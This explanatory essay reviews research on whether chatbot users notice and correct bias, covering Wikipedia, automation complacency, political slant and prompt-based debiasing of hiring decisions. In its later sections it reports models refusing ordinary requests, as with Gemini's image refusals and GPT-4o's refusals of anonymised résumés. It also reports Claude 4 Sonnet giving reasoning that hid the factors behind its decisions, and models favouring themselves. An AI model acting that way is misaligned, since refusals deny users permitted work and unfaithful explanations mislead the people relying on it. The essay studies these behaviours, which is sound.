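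Steinsson (2023), in *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss*, coded the opening sections of 63 Wikipedia articles on topics with links to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism, year by year up to 2020. Early versions often gave both sides equal standing. The article on homeopathy, for instance, reported the views of both advocates and critics, but by 2020 its first line called homeopathy pseudoscientific. None of the 63 articles moved in the opposite direction.

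Part of the explanation is how Wikipedia handles disagreement. If other editors object to a change, they restore the old version, which stands until people agree on the article's discussion page. If they cannot agree, they can ask the wider community, and elected administrators or arbitrators can punish editors who keep fighting. The site keeps a public record of nearly every edit, so anyone can see who changed what and undo it. Editors also wrote stricter rules on reliable sources in 2005, on fringe theories in 2007 and on medical sources in 2008.

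Steinsson attributes much of the change to which editors stayed. Those who wanted a firm line against fringe views won the early disputes, and many of their opponents gave up or were banned. This is different from users gradually getting wiser. The outcome was not inevitable, since the Croatian edition had the same core rules and gave credence to false history. Larry Sanger, the co-founder who wrote the original neutrality rule, has condemned the way editors came to interpret it.

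Political slant seems to have declined too. According to *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025), bias on American political topics fell steadily over the English edition's first ten years, particularly as editors added articles and filled gaps. The Daily Herald reported an example from a Harvard study that measured slant by counting partisan phrases. In 2006 the article on Afghanistan leaned right at first, then leaned left after a series of edits, and moved back to neutral over the following months.

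The sourcing rules had measurable effects. *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues, 2023) used software to find sentences that needed a citation. The share without one fell by about 20 percentage points between 2010 and 2020. In 2018 editors began a shared list of sources they considered unreliable. After a source was listed, the typical time before someone removed a reference to it fell by more than two thirds. Individual editors also seemed to learn. New editors who had worked on an article on the same day as an experienced one went on to use fewer unreliable sources than similar newcomers who had not, though the researchers matched the two groups rather than assigning people to them at random.

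Wikipedia readers rarely look at the sources an article cites. In *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020) recorded how people who never edited used the references in English articles. They clicked on a reference in about one of every 300 page views, and over a month nobody clicked on 93% of the linked sources. They held the mouse over a footnote to see what it cited, which takes about a second, on only 1.4% of page views.

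Readers clicked on citations more often in short and low-quality articles. Piccardi and colleagues think these readers were more likely looking for information the article lacked than showing healthy suspicion. Readers may also have good reason to check so little, because editors already do a lot of checking. Wikipedia's readers didn't need to learn to correct it, because one editor's correction reaches everyone who opens the page afterwards, whereas a reworded chatbot prompt helps only the person who typed it.

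### Cockpits and clinics

Even pilots and doctors, who are trained, use the same aids for years and can kill people by making mistakes, are prone to automation complacency, which means checking a usually reliable aid too little. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), the main review of the subject, traces it to attention. It occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one. In the standard laboratory experiment, volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitors the engine gauges. They miss more of the system's failures when it has been consistently reliable than when its reliability varies.

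Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency among both experts and novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. They reached similar conclusions about automation bias, which is a tendency of the user, not the machine. Users may miss a problem that the aid failed to flag, or follow the aid when it is wrong. For example, a radiologist might search less carefully in the parts of a mammogram that the software left unmarked, or a pilot might shut down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, although they may reduce it. It affected teams as well as individuals, so adding a second person does not reliably prevent it.

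The review predates chatbots, and someone reading a chatbot's answer may not have to monitor gauges or fuel at the same time. But people often use chatbots because they have other things to do, and checking an answer uses up some of the time the chatbot saved.

Some of this neglect is sensible. If an aid errs in 10 of every 100 cases and a user checks them all and catches nine of the ten errors, one error gets through. If the aid then improves until it errs once in 500 cases and she stops checking, only 0.2 errors per 100 cases get through, so she is better off despite her complacency.

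If a chatbot gets better at facts each year but its political slant stays the same, users who check its answers less, as Altman feared they would, also catch less of the slant.

### When users did adapt

People learned to deal with some errors in these tools and in search engines, mostly errors that showed quickly. When a search fails, the user knows within seconds and tries other words. But someone who believes a fake photograph may never find out that it is fake, and a pilot whose automated aid fails once in several years gets used to not checking it.

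It also helped when people suffered the consequences of their own mistakes. Victims of email scams lose their own money, and a Wikipedia editor who relies on a bad source may see her work deleted. But personal consequences are not enough by themselves, since pilots have their lives at stake and still become complacent.

Finally, people who adapted usually had a second source to check. A Wikipedia editor can compare a sentence with the source it cites, and a person with a suspicious email can ring the bank. People looking at a single photograph have nothing to compare it with. Yet Wikipedia's readers can also open the sources with one click and almost never do, presumably because nothing on the page makes them suspicious.

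These conditions come from comparing a handful of histories, and nobody has tested them together, but they fit the difference between factual errors and bias rather well. If a chatbot gives the wrong departure time for a train, the user misses the train and checks the timetable next time. If it writes a less enthusiastic reference letter for a woman than for an equally good man, this harms her and not the manager who asked for the letter. Readers of a politically slanted summary have plenty of other sources to compare it with, but nothing goes wrong for them that would prompt them to look. Flattery can do the user serious harm, as when a chatbot praises a bad business plan, but the harm may not appear until a year later, when there are many other possible causes.

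## Whether users notice bias in an AI answer

Biased answers rarely cause trouble for the people who read them, so users mostly have to notice the bias from the answers themselves. One answer is seldom enough. If a manager asks a chatbot which of two equally good applicants to interview first, and it picks the man over the woman, that may be bias, but a fair chatbot would also pick the man half the time. The manager can't tell from this one choice, because the bias exists only in the pattern across many such choices.

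### How many answers it takes

Suppose the chatbot picks the man in 60% of such cases. To tell this apart from an even split, the manager needs enough cases to make chance an unlikely explanation. By the usual statistical standard, her test should wrongly accuse a fair chatbot only 5% of the time and catch the biased one 80% of the time. The number of independent cases this takes is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194.

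1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The square roots measure how much a single choice varies by chance, first for a fair chatbot and then for the biased one. The divisor is the size of the bias. If she asks such a question once a week, she needs almost four years and has to keep a tally. Halving the bias roughly quadruples the number of cases, so detecting a 55:45 split takes 783 cases, while a 70:30 split takes 47.

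Her impression after ten cases would be very unreliable. A fair chatbot would pick the man six or more times in 38% of sets of ten cases, and the biased one would pick him five times or fewer in 37%.

In practice, applicants are never exactly equal, so every choice has an innocent explanation, and the company will probably have replaced the model before her four years are up. She could test for bias faster by swapping the names on the two applications and asking again. She would have to repeat this many times, because a model's answers vary between attempts, but with a little software she could collect a few hundred cases in an afternoon. Auditors run similar tests, and users can read their findings. But few people would run such a test, or look for an audit, unless they already suspected bias.

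Comparing answers with a friend may not help much either. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes an MIT project studying what chatbots tell voters. The researchers warned voters against treating AI as a neutral source, but said it was too early to draw definitive conclusions about systemic bias. They were still working out how to analyse their data rigorously, and an ordinary voter has far less data than they do.

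Open partisanship, such as a chatbot writing that only a fool would vote for a certain party, is much easier to spot than a subtle slant. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), experimenters made some chatbots lean left and others lean right, and most participants recognised which was which. But in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), 26.6% of participants were wrong about whether a chatbot had mostly agreed or disagreed with their views. The instructions had named the chatbot's party, but some chatbots disagreed with participants from the same party or agreed with participants from the other one, which may have caused confusion. In experiments with opinionated writing assistants, where the slant was subtler, most participants were unaware of it.

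### A list of links and a single answer

Ofcom's *User experiences of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Search* (2025) distinguishes tools that return a ranked list of links from tools that select sources and answer directly in ordinary language. In a list, a campaign group's page may appear just above a newspaper's, and the titles alone can show that people disagree. When a model writes one answer from the same pages, it leaves out some of their content, and the reader cannot see what is missing.

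A post on a British government design blog, *When AI answers the question, what happens to the user journey* (2026), argues that AI answers are usually "incomplete in ways that matter" rather than wrong. It gives the example of a teenager leaving school who may not know to search for "apprenticeships". If an answer about her options leaves out apprenticeships, she won't learn from it that they exist.

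In *Search Engines in the AI Era*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025) observed 21 people using Google and one of three answer engines, which write a summary with links to sources. They asked the participants, mostly doctoral students, researchers and industry experts, to put the same questions to both. Some questions came from public debates, such as "Why should zoos exist?" Nineteen participants complained that the answer engines gave only one side. Some opened the cited pages and found that they covered both sides.

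So people can notice a one-sided answer. But these participants had Google's results for comparison, a researcher asking them to think aloud, and questions worded to show which side the asker wanted to hear. On Google, they hovered over about 12 sources per question and clicked on about four, while on the answer engines they hovered over two and clicked on one. Part of this gap was unavoidable because the answer engines displayed only about four sources.

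A comparison within the answer engines avoids that problem. When a question went against participants' own opinions, they hovered over about three sources and clicked on 1.7, on average. When it matched their opinions, they hovered over 1.1 and clicked on 0.5. The sample is small, but the difference was statistically significant. This counts against the adaptation claim, because people who already agree with a slanted answer are the least likely to notice the slant unaided and, in this study, also checked the least. One participant said that seeing a citation was enough: "I don't verify it."

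Even users who look at a citation may not realise what kind of source it is. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes a September 2026 article in Politico magazine by two analysts at NewsGuard, which studies the reliability of news. NewsGuard asked seven chatbots questions about the midterm elections. About 81 of the 168 responses (48.2%) cited "pink slime" sites, which are partisan websites posing as independent local news, and only one of those responses mentioned that the source was partisan.

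NewsGuard based its questions on those sites' own recent coverage, so chatbots probably cite them much less often in everyday use. The chatbots also cited left-leaning pink slime sites three times as often as right-leaning ones. The analysts think this may be more because the left-leaning sites post far more often than because the chatbots are biased. A voter reading one answer would see a citation to what looked like a local newspaper, but not the imbalance or the reason for it.

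Ordinary search results are not necessarily more reliable than AI answers. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots failed less often than search engines. A search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page led only to false information. In most cases, the AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as the search results linked to them. A list of links helps people notice bias when the links disagree, but not when they all lead to the same false story.

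Users describe themselves as careful with AI answers. Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Exploring consumers' search behaviours* (2025) reports interviews with 58 British people who used AI assistants to look things up. They said they were discerning about the answers because they had heard that the tools can state false things with confidence. When a lot was at stake, as with an expensive purchase, they said they checked with a search engine, partly because it let them see the sources. IMA's *How Generative AI is reshaping search and online safety* (2025) summarizes Ofcom's *The Era of Answer Engines* (2025), which draws on 24 interviews of its own. According to the summary, most people still went back to conventional search for questions about health, money or the law, although a conversational answer could feel authoritative enough that people skipped the check.

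These habits help people catch factual errors more than bias, because a person can look up the price of a hotel room but not whether an answer left out the best argument against its conclusion.

People may also check less than they say. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a six-country survey, found that only a third of people who saw AI search answers said they consistently clicked through to the sources, and 28% said they rarely or never did. A policy brief by interface, a European think tank, cites a Pew Research Center analysis in which users were only about half as likely to click on a search link when Google showed an AI summary. Many of those who didn't click presumably already had what they needed.

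### Who notices demographic bias

People can see many cases at once and still miss a bias. Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar tested this in three online experiments with 769 people, reported in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025). They built 12 versions of a prototype AI system that recognises emotions in faces and showed participants the kind of photographs it had learned from.

Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes three experiments on whether people notice racial bias in an AI system's training data. In the first, the happy faces in the data were mostly white and the sad ones mostly Black. In the second, some participants saw only white faces. The third added the reverse of each version, plus one in which race and emotion were unrelated, and had equal numbers of Black and white participants. The researchers asked everyone whether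 the system treated every racial group equally, and across the three experiments most people noticed no bias.

The result may understate what people noticed. Someone could see that all the sad faces were Black without concluding that the system would treat Black people unfairly, because drawing that conclusion takes some knowledge of how training works. *Communicating and Combating Algorithmic Bias* (2024), an earlier experiment with 597 people, found that signs of racial diversity in the training data, or among the people who labelled it, did raise trust and expectations of fairness. Perhaps people notice diversity more easily than a lack of it.

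Participants in the later study mostly began to see bias when the system performed badly for one group, for instance by misreading Black people's faces while reading white people's correctly. This suggests that people do react to unfair treatment when they can see it. But the experiment showed participants the results for both groups, while chatbot users normally see only their own.

Black participants were more likely than white participants to notice the skewed photographs, mostly when the unhappy faces were Black. Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, found a similar pattern in interviews with 25 people about ChatGPT. The nine non-binary or transgender participants noted condescending and stereotyped answers. The eight women pointed to emotional and traditional portrayals of women. The eight men saw a lack of diversity but had fewer concerns. The interviews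 were long conversations about gender with a small group, so we cannot infer from them how often users notice these problems unprompted.

Gaba and colleagues also showed how to make the differences visible. They wrote four prompts, such as "Tell me a story about a person buying a car", and made versions that replaced "person" with "man", "woman" or "non-binary person". They ran each version ten times, which produced 40 stories for each of the four terms. The stories about men were mostly about careers, while those about women were more about growth and emotions. Non-binary characters often struggled with their identity or campaigned for inclusion, even in stories about buying a car.

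ChatGPT praised the resilience of all kinds of characters, and a reader who saw only one story, about a non-binary student called Alex who stands up to people using the wrong pronouns, might well find it sympathetic. The stereotype appears only across many stories, when non-binary characters repeatedly face the same hardship while male characters look for jobs.

The people a biased answer portrays badly may be the most likely to notice the bias, but they often never see the answer. For example, when someone uses a chatbot to write a reference letter, the person it describes may never read it.

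Telling people that material comes from AI does not seem to make them examine it more closely. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) reported an experiment with 122 Spanish speakers. The main questionnaire mixed 20 biased statements taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions, such as "Men suppress their feelings", with 20 accurate ones written by people, such as "Women tend to hold fewer positions of power". Participants rated how much they agreed with each. In one version, the researchers told them that some of the statements were AI-generated, but not which ones.

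Fifty-eight people completed both versions, five days apart. Their typical agreement with the biased statements was 3 on a five-point scale with or without the notice, and their typical response time was 2.93 seconds without it and 2.97 with it. The notice slowed people by about 0.3 seconds on the accurate statements, though the effect was clear in only one of the two groups.

Even without the notice, participants agreed more with the accurate statements, which got a typical rating of 4, than with the stereotypes. That may reflect some resistance to bias, or they may have agreed more simply because those statements were true. The two sets of statements also differed in wording and length. Autocomplete suggestions are much shorter than a chatbot's answers, but the notice resembles the standing warning under many chatbots that they can make mistakes, and neither identifies which sentence to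 doubt.

### What readers perceive as political slant

The best evidence that people notice bias comes from politics. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models. They had 10,007 Americans compare the answers in pairs without knowing which model wrote which. These readers, including many Democrats, perceived nearly all the models as leaning left.

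*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats saw it in all but one company's models, though Republicans thought it was stronger. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, whose average slant was statistically indistinguishable from neutral. On 18 of the 30 questions, readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning.

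One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the country should abolish it because execution gives people no second chance. The answer did not mention victims' families or deterrence, and readers rated it as left-leaning. Most Americans have heard the arguments about the death penalty, so they can supply the missing ones themselves. This would be harder with a local zoning dispute, or with any subject they were using the chatbot to learn about.

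The study is strong evidence that users are not simply blind to slant, but its readers had advantages that users normally lack. They saw two answers to the same question, the topics were openly political, and the researchers had asked them to judge the slant. Each reader made only about 18 comparisons on average, and the results are precise because they pool 180,126 of them. Westwood and his colleagues showed that a large group of readers can detect slant when asked about it, which doesn't show that one person would notice it during a conversation about school vouchers.

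They also tested instructing the models to take a neutral stance as a remedy. The answers then used more words like "balance", "complex" and "sides", and readers saw them as more neutral and higher in quality. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), the instruction reduced perceived slant particularly among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models.

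Because the measure was perception, it is hard to tell how much the answers became more balanced and how much they only sounded more balanced. A neutral answer on the death penalty from one of Google's models presented strong arguments from both sides, so at least some of the content changed. But readers who take cautious wording for neutrality could easily miss the slant in an answer that hedges every sentence but omits one side's best argument.

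### Actual slant or the reader's own politics

Readers' own views may also affect whether they see bias. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (2023), a review of research on media bias, describes the hostile media phenomenon, in which people see news coverage as biased against their own side whatever its actual position. The effect is stronger among people with more extreme party loyalties.

Westwood and his colleagues found that Democrats saw a slant to the left in the answers from seven of the eight companies. This is the best reason to think that readers were responding to something in the answers, because if they had only been seeing bias against their own side, Democrats would have seen a slant to the right. Readers' own politics probably still affected how much slant they saw, since Republicans saw more of it than Democrats did.

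*Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) also objects that some people answer such surveys insincerely to send a partisan message. That could inflate Republicans' ratings of slant, but Democrats had no obvious motive to accuse chatbots of favoring Democrats. Some Democrats may have heard so often that AI leans left that they expected it. That expectation might raise the ratings of all the models, but it can't easily explain why readers who didn't know the models' names found OpenAI's so much more slanted than Google's. I therefore trust the ranking of the companies more than the overall amount of slant.

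Readers might also mistake facts for slant. Westwood and his colleagues doubt that this happened, because most of their topics involve questions of value that facts cannot settle, and because members of both parties and independents all saw slant. Hall acknowledged to Harrison that a correct answer may not always seem neutral, and he and his coauthors plan to test questions on which the facts are clear.

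What people have heard about a chatbot matters more when they know which one they are judging. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), participants talked to ChatGPT and then said which way, if any, they thought it was biased. Some had first been warned that it was biased against their own party. Without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to see a bias against their side. The warnings made people in both parties more likely to see such a bias, and the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant. Some people in each party therefore thought the same chatbot favored the other party, so at least one group was mistaken.

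A chatbot's reputation can also be wrong or out of date. Elon Musk's company xAI, the maker of Grok, advertises its commitment to unbiased output, but in the 2025 study both Democrats and Republicans perceived its models as the second most left-leaning of the eight companies'. A year later, researchers asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's leaned mainly right. The two studies used different questions and ways of judging bias, so the models may have changed less than the results suggest. But a user who correctly learned in early 2025 to adjust for Grok's left lean might have been correcting in the wrong direction by May 2026.

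## Whether a better prompt removes the bias

A user who has noticed a bias can tell the chatbot, for example, to be neutral, to ignore an applicant's race or to treat men and women alike. Researchers have tested such instructions on many models since 2023. Some instructions worked very well, mostly in simple tasks, and others made almost no difference.

### What an instruction changes

A model's answers depend on the text it receives and on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. When someone sends a message, the software combines the system prompt, the conversation so far and the new message into one text. The model uses its weights to calculate a probability for each possible next word in that text. Adding "ignore the candidate's gender" changes the text, and therefore the probabilities, but not the weights. The user therefore has to repeat the instruction in the next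 conversation, unless the chatbot has a setting that adds it automatically.

An instruction can change the answers a great deal without reducing the bias. Suppose a model would hire 60% of women and 50% of equally qualified men. Researchers often convert such percentages into log odds,

logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)],

and measure the bias as the difference between the two groups, which here is 0.41. If the user tells the model to be stricter and this lowers everyone's log odds by 1, it will hire about 36% of the women and 27% of the men. The model is now much stricter, but the difference in log odds is still 0.41. An instruction reduces the bias only if it affects the two groups differently, and by about the right amount.

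Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, saw something similar in older models such as GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA 2. They submitted 120 résumés under different names and pronouns, and asked the models whether to hire each candidate and what to pay. Asking the models to explain their answers made them 15% to 40% less likely to hire, but did not reliably reduce the differences between men and women. Adding a line about diversity that told the models to evaluate everyone fairly did not reliably reduce them either. The models were more likely to hire women, but most offered them less money. A general push in women's favor would therefore have reduced the bias in pay but increased the bias in hiring.

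Instructions seem to work best when they name the bias and the model can easily tell what they apply to. For example, a prompt that describes a 60-year-old Black woman and says that race must not affect the decision identifies both the information to ignore and the decision. The instruction to take a neutral stance, which made political answers seem less slanted to readers, was similarly direct. But a model may also associate women with weddings and men with management, which can affect whom it picks for a task even though nothing in the request looks like discrimination.

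The instruction also leaves the forbidden information in the text, where it can still affect the model's calculations. In a simulated hiring task, *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found no significant differences in hiring rates between demographic groups, but it did find differences in the models' internal signals that influence those rates. A different prompt might turn these differences into unequal hiring, though the experiment did not establish this.

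### Simple decisions and realistic ones

One of the earliest tests produced some of the best results. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) tested the company's model Claude 2.0 with 70 yes-or-no questions about decisions such as loans, visas and job offers. Each question included a paragraph describing a person, and the researchers varied the person's age, gender and race to produce 9,450 versions. They recorded the probability that the model would answer yes, which was always the good outcome for the person. Without special instructions, the model favored women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavored people over 60.

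Two instructions worked especially well. One told the model that discrimination was illegal. The other told it that the profile included personal details only because of a technical quirk, and that it should decide as if they had been removed. With these instructions, the average difference between groups fell to about 0.15 in log odds. If one group got a yes 50% of the time, a difference of that size would mean the other got a yes about 54% of the time. The decisions also stayed close to the original ones, with a correlation of about 0.92, so the model wasn't avoiding discrimination by giving everyone the same answer, which would have made it useless.

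The bias also increased when the questions were written in an emotional style and decreased when they were written as a dry list of facts. It varied about as much between writing styles as between instructions, so users may change it without meaning to. Tamkin and colleagues warned that longer material, such as résumés, might produce different results.

Two years later, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) confirmed that warning. Karvonen and Marks asked models whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in names, which signalled race and gender. They tried four instructions against bias, including one of Tamkin's. In a simple version of the task, the instructions kept the gaps between groups close to zero. They then added details that an employer might well include, such as the company's name, its location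 and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page.

The gaps grew even though the instructions stayed the same. With Mistral's Small 24B, the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates rose from 2 percentage points to 11, in favor of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. The gender gaps favored women and were generally smaller. Meta's description contained phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have explained the result, but deleting them made little difference.

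Asking the three commercial models to reason step by step before deciding removed the measurable bias with Meta's description, but the bias returned when the prompt limited them to accepting the top 10% of candidates. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its stated reasoning never mentioned either, so a recruiter reading it would have seen only ordinary comments about skills and experience.

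Karvonen and Marks got better results by changing the model's internal calculations. At each stage of processing, a model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, or vector. They compared the average vectors for texts about Black and white people to find the direction, *u*, in which the two differed, and did the same for men and women. While the model was making a decision, they replaced each vector *v* with

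v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Here v·u measures how far the vector lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If one group averages 3 and the other averages 1, every vector gets a value of 2 in that direction and otherwise stays the same. The model can then no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart.

This kept the gaps below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1. It worked even when the only clue to race was a historically Black college on the résumé. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. But the method requires access to the model's internals, so Karvonen and Marks could test it only on models that anyone can download. A recruiter typing into ChatGPT could not use it, though an engineer at a hiring software company could use it with a downloadable model.

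Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested a very explicit instruction in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*. They had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, score 60 Japanese-style résumés from 1 to 10. Each résumé appeared under 12 male and 12 female names. On average, the same résumé scored 0.16 points higher with a female name. The researchers then told the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely, and not to infer gender from the name. The difference fell to 0.14 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. The bias appeared to shrink somewhat in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, but it grew in Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers tried only one wording, so another might work better.

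Removing the names eliminated almost all the bias, which was nearly certain to happen because the name was the only difference between the male and female versions. The result is still useful, because a recruiter can delete a name without any technical skill. But GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests in which a placeholder had replaced the name. Real résumés also contain other clues, such as colleges and hobbies. Karvonen and Marks found that models favored candidates linked to historically Black colleges even when their résumés were otherwise anonymous.

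Asking the model for an explanation is another popular remedy, but it is no more reliable in newer models than in those Gerszberg and her colleagues tested. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tried it on 18 models judging anonymised résumés. Bias fell in some models and rose in others, with no significant overall trend.

The adaptation claim depends heavily on how well the prompt works. In the earlier example, a prompt that removed half the bias lowered the average bias across all users by 10%. A prompt that removed only 15%, roughly the reduction Hoffstedde and colleagues measured, would lower the average by 3%. None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, which may follow such instructions better.

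### Biases that instructions do not name

A model can pass a direct test of prejudice and still make stereotyped choices. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) first gave GPT-4 standard bias tests. When a question did not give enough information to tell which of two people had done something, GPT-4 said so 98% of the time. They then gave GPT-4 and seven other models a list of words and asked them to write one of two names or groups next to each.

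In one example, GPT-4 assigned school subjects to "girl" or "boy". It gave seven subjects to each, and five of the girl's were in the arts and humanities, while five of the boy's were in science and mathematics. The researchers' bias score adds the two stereotyped shares and subtracts 1, giving

5/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.43.

When GPT-4 sorted pleasant and unpleasant words between "white" and "black", it gave every pleasant word to white and every unpleasant word to black. Its score was 1, which means a complete association, while 0 means none. Across all eight models, Bai and her colleagues found stereotyped associations on 19 of the 21 topics they tested.

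Similar stereotypes appeared when the models made decisions. GPT-4 tended to assign a wedding workshop to Julia and a management workshop to Ben when asked which of them should lead each. It was also more likely to recommend a Black candidate for a secretary job and a white candidate for an executive job. The bias was weaker when the question was about only one person. For example, GPT-4 answered yes 91% of the time when asked whether a female student should study science. Asking about people separately may therefore help more than asking for fairness, though Karvonen and Marks still found bias when models evaluated one candidate at a time.

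When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check its own answers for bias, it mostly failed to detect it, so a user who asks a chatbot whether its last answer was biased may get false reassurance. Their main experiments did not test whether an instruction could remove the associations. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) cites more direct evidence from Zhao and colleagues, who found that methods for reducing explicit bias may leave implicit associations unchanged.

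Some biases are so unexpected that few users would think to correct them. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found that models favor products and people associated with themselves. The researchers told GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash which model each was, sometimes falsely, then asked them to rate job candidates who had praised one chatbot and dismissed another, and security software and medical chatbots built on different models. The ratings usually favored whatever matched the assigned identity. Most of the differences were less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, but they could matter in a close decision.

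In January 2026 the researchers repeated six of these tests with a system prompt that told the models to be "neutral and unbiased". They estimated that the option matching the assigned identity would get the higher rating 66.1% of the time without the instruction and 64.9% with it. An even split would be 50%, so the instruction removed only about 7% of the bias. The effect of the assigned identity on GPT-4o's ratings of job candidates fell by about 40%, but the other five tests showed no clear change.

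Lehr and colleagues also ran a word-association test. When they told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, its answers favored GPT over Gemini 94% of the time without the instruction and 84% with it. Gemini favored its own name about 99% of the time either way. The instruction did not mention chatbots or their makers, and one that named the bias might have worked better. But users could write such an instruction only if they already suspected that a chatbot might prefer job applicants who like it.

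*Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several other ways of changing the prompt in simulated surveys, where a model answers questions as a particular kind of person would. Researchers and companies sometimes use these surveys instead of interviewing real people. The study compared the simulated answers with those of real respondents and found that models tend to give kinder, safer and more socially approved answers than people do. In about 20 models, the bias was clearest on questions about social approval, where every model had it, and about avoiding harm, where all but one did. The average shift on avoiding harm was modest. On a question with four possible answers, it was equivalent to about a quarter of the simulated respondents moving one step towards the more benevolent end.

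The researchers tested different prompts on three of the models. Translating the questions into Chinese changed the size of the bias in some cases but never its direction. The bias shrank but did not disappear when they asked a model to predict what a person would choose instead of answering as that person, or to reconsider whether its answer fitted the person's background. Even when the prompts described the people as selfish and tolerant of harm, the models' answers on avoiding harm were at least as benevolent as the real human average.

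Li and colleagues did not test a simple instruction to be neutral. What worked was a calculation outside the prompt. They asked each question twice, once with a description of the person and once without, and adjusted the probability of each answer *a*:

P*(a) ∝ P(a | person) / P(a | no description)^α.

The correction makes an answer less likely if the model tends to give it regardless of whom it is supposed to imitate. α sets the strength of the correction, and at zero nothing changes. In one of the models, a value of about 0.5 brought all six measured types of bias close to the human baseline. A value of 1 sometimes overcorrected. Researchers with access to the model's probabilities can apply this correction, but ordinary chatbot users see only the finished answer.

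### Corrections that go too far

Google's Gemini image generator became the best-known case of overcorrection in February 2024. Users who asked it for historical pictures got Black and Asian people in German uniforms from the Second World War, and Black and Native American people among the founders of the United States. It also refused some ordinary requests for pictures of white people. About three weeks after launching the feature, Google stopped it from generating any images of people.

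Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained on the company's blog that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people. This was reasonable, since earlier image generators often showed a doctor or a chief executive as a white man, but the tuning did not account for requests where a range made no sense. Raghavan also said that Gemini had become far more cautious than Google intended. Some users reported that Gemini was adding words about ethnicity and gender to their requests before generating the pictures, although he did not describe the mechanism in detail.

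Users quickly noticed Gemini's error because they knew roughly what the German army looked like in 1943. If Gemini had overcorrected pictures of present-day accountants, few people could have said what the right mix was. Users still depended on Google to fix it, and the company began to restore pictures of people about six months later, with a new image model.

Users who write their own corrections can make the same mistake, especially if they get the direction of the bias wrong. Someone who has read about discrimination against women might tell a model to take special care to treat female applicants fairly. But most of the recent models in these hiring experiments already favored women when judging one résumé at a time. In Gerszberg and colleagues' experiments, one prompt intended to reduce bias left LLaMA 2 13B up to three times as likely to hire a woman as an otherwise identical man.

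The direction of the bias can also change from one version of a model to the next. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared 14 models as screeners of job applications, using more than 24,000 pairs of applications for each. OpenAI's 2023 model favored white applicants by 2.12 percentage points. In 2024 the gap was 0.61 points in favor of Black applicants, and by 2026 there was no measurable gap. This improvement did not depend on users finding a better prompt. A prompt saved in 2023 to counteract the bias against Black applicants might have added to a bias in their favor a year later.

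The task also affects which way the bias goes. GPT-4 steered Black candidates towards the secretary's job when Bai and her colleagues asked it to divide two jobs between two people, while GPT-4o favored Black candidates when Karvonen and Marks asked it to decide, one candidate at a time, whether to offer an interview. These were different models, so the task may not explain the whole difference. But a recruiter who learned about the bias from one of these experiments could easily correct in the wrong direction when using a model for the other task. Telling the model to ignore race is safer than telling it to favor or protect a group, because the user doesn't need to know which way the bias goes.

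### People who never see the prompt

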